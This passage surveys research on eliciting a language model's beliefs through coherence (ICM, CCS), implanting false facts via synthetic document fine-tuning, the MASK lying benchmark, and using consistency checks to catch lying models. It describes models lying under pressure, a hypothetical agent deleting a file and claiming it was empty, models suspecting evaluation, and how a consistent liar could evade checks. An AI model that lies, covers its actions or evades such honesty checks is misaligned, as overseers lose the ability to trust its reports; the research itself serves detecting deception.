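A later method has been far more successful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which takes a collection of unlabelled claims and searches for the most coherent way to label them true or false. It scores a labelled set D by

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled claims) − I(D).

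The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how confidently a pre-trained model can predict the label yᵢ of each claim xᵢ from all the others. I(D) counts simple contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to one arithmetic problem as true. α sets the balance between the two.

The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately, because the search can revise its earlier choices.

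Developers can use the resulting labels to train a model or put them in its prompt as examples. Wen and colleagues trained models of the Llama family on them and compared the results with CCS and with training on labels from people or an answer key:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer correct? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
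| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The TruthfulQA result is impressive because earlier consistency measures had failed on that benchmark due to repeated misconceptions. ICM also worked on a task that people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human annotators.

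Logic contributes less to these results than ICM's name suggests. Without the count of contradictions, accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave everything the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute their success mainly to mutual predictability. The coherence ICM maximizes is thus mostly a fit with patterns the model learned from text, which is quite different from satisfying the AGM postulates or the rules of probability.

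In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They study learners that have a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions, and that penalize answers which are improbable under some prior distribution. The prior closest to the distribution that generated the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. A pre-trained model is the best available approximation to that distribution, so the supervision comes from the model itself. If the model is badly wrong about a subject, maximizing coherence has no better information to draw on.

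### When the most coherent labels are not the true ones

Wen and colleagues deliberately designed a task that ICM would fail. They asked which of two poems was better, and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since how a language model judges poetry has little to do with the sun. For a test of truthfulness, a property more prominent than truth is a bigger risk, because the method would then confidently label statements by that property instead.

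In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by testing CCS and several other methods on two Llama 3.1 models. They replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute, in which the model labels some examples and then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in context.

The first test used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than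 their correctness.

The mix of examples also mattered. When at least 99 percent of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no method trained on that set distinguished safe from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the bigger model but did poorly on the smaller one. On the bigger model, a small amount of ground truth on an easy, unrelated subject worked better than coherence on the subject itself.

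The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed. They could measure the failures because they had answer keys, but people would mostly use the methods where none exist.

ICM can also recover opinions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it to infer how people in a given country or political group would answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples, a Llama model correctly predicted the answers of national groups 71.7 percent of the time and those of American political groups 81.9 percent of the time. With labels from the actual surveys, the figures were 71.2 and 81.0 percent. Mahbub and colleagues present this as a way to serve people with different values. The result also supports the argument about simulated characters,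 because the same search returns the views of Democrats or Republicans depending on the prompt. Where the two groups disagree about a fact, at least one of the two coherent sets of answers contains a falsehood.

### False facts implanted by training

Coherence can pick out something other than truth by accident, but a developer can also deliberately train a model on a coherent falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time, and measured how deeply the model seemed to believe them. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world where it is true, including background and consequences.

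They compared three ways of implanting a fact: putting it in the model's standing instructions, altering selected weights directly, and synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that fit the invented world, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered three aspects of belief:

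- Generality: does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? Slocum and colleagues asked for the code for a smart oven, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
- Robustness: does the belief survive a challenge? They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions.
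- Internal representation: do probes that distinguish true statements from false ones classify the implanted fact as true?

Direct editing of the weights performed poorly throughout. Facts in the instructions influenced the model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents did best, and its success depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Generality | Robustness | Ordinary truth probe | Stricter probe |
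|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Event before that date | A golfer rejected a move to a rival league in 2022 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Three of five passed |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Passed | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Failed |
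| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker | Often failed | Often failed | Failed |

A stricter test looked for any internal difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues gave a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a fact it had not seen. This method is powerful, but it requires knowing which of the other facts are false. A probe might also detect the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, so a probe classifying an implanted fact as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

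Coherence testing works on some of these models. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A tester could notice that contradiction without knowing any physics. The more plausible facts are harder to detect this way, because the models often defended them in debate with supporting details from the invented world. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, extra reasoning had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs, even though the prompt asked the model to look for contradictions with its other knowledge.

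The method takes a training run for each fact, but a single run may eventually be enough. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model once, on documents about many facts, to accept any fact that appears between special markers in its prompt. The resulting models came close to those with individually implanted facts on some tests and fell short on others. Their rate of belief was still rising as the number of training facts increased.

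### A model that says what it does not believe

A model with an implanted fact may be honest when it states that fact, since it seems to believe it. Lying is a different problem, which the MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues tests for by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its statements when it has no obvious reason to lie.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a different figure. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition in separate sessions. Another language model records the answer each response asserts. MASK counts a lie when the model's statement under pressure differs from the answer it gives consistently to the neutral prompts,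 and it counts evasive responses separately.

This is a consistency check. The correct answer matters only for the separate accuracy score, so a tester could look for lies the same way on questions whose answers nobody knows. Across ten models released by early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. These figures are approximate, because the automatic verdicts agreed with hand labelling on only 86.4 percent of a sample of 150.

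The comparison can't detect a model that lies consistently. Suppose a model represents Canberra as the capital of Australia but has some reason to tell everyone that it is Sydney. It answers "Sydney" both to the neutral prompts and under pressure, so S = B, and MASK classifies it as an honest model with a false belief. The neutral prompts reveal only what the model is disposed to answer, which is the known limit of revealed belief. Ren and colleagues found that models tended to admit their lies when asked afterwards, but a consistent liar could deny having lied.

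A prompt is neutral only if the model has no reason to lie in response. A model with something to hide from its developers has such a reason whenever it thinks they are asking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models now often suspect they are being evaluated.

One part of MASK doesn't depend on neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one of them, the model's private instructions state the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Because the tester knows what the model was told, the tester can detect a lie even if the model lies consistently. But this works only for facts the tester supplied, so it can't reveal what the model believes about anything else.

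### Whether more questions make lying costly

A tester can respond by asking more questions. A model that claims Sydney is Australia's capital must also give answers that fit this claim when asked where parliament meets, where foreign embassies are and why Canberra exists. If each question comes in a fresh session, the model can't look up its earlier answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having an adversary devise the ones the model is most likely to fail. A truthful model needs no special preparation for these checks, because the facts are already consistent with each other.

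If a lying model slips on 1 percent of related questions, independently each time, then 300 questions will expose at least one slip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But a slip doesn't prove that the model is lying, because honest models also contradict themselves and some checks are flawed. Suppose an honest model would fail 1 percent of the checks and a lying model 2 percent. Out of 1,000 checks, the tester should expect about 10 failures from the honest model and 20 from the lying one. To recognize 20 as too many, she has to know how often an honest model of similar ability fails, and she needs a model she already trusts to measure that.

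The effort needed to keep a lie consistent also depends on how many other beliefs it affects. A false law of gravity conflicts with much of physics, which is probably why it was hard to implant. But suppose an AI agent deletes a user's file and then says the file was empty. If no copy exists, hardly anything else the agent knows bears on whether the file was empty, so an adversary has little to ask about. Users may most need to detect lies of this sort.

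Slocum and colleagues instructed some models to believe a false fact without changing their weights, so the models presumably still contained the correct information. Their behaviour offers some evidence on how well a model can keep up a pretence. They applied the falsehood to coding tasks and to questions several steps removed from it, so varied questions did little to expose them. Direct challenges and debate worked much better, which supports using an adversary instead of just a longer list of questions. However, these models had no reason of their own to keep up the pretence, and a model that did might be harder to expose. It could answer each question by working out what someone who believed the falsehood would say, and language models are good at playing characters.

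If developers train the model on the checks it fails, it can learn either to stop lying or to lie more consistently, and a reward for coherence is the same in both cases. It is therefore safer to use the adversary's questions only for testing.

A tester can make lying still riskier by mixing in questions whose answers she knows. If she can check 5 percent of the questions, and the model can't tell which ones, then a model that lies on 50 questions has about an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of never lying on one she can check. A false answer might still be an honest mistake, but she can compare the model's error rate with its error rate on similar questions where it has no reason to lie. The method fails if the model can recognize the questions nobody can check and lies only on those.
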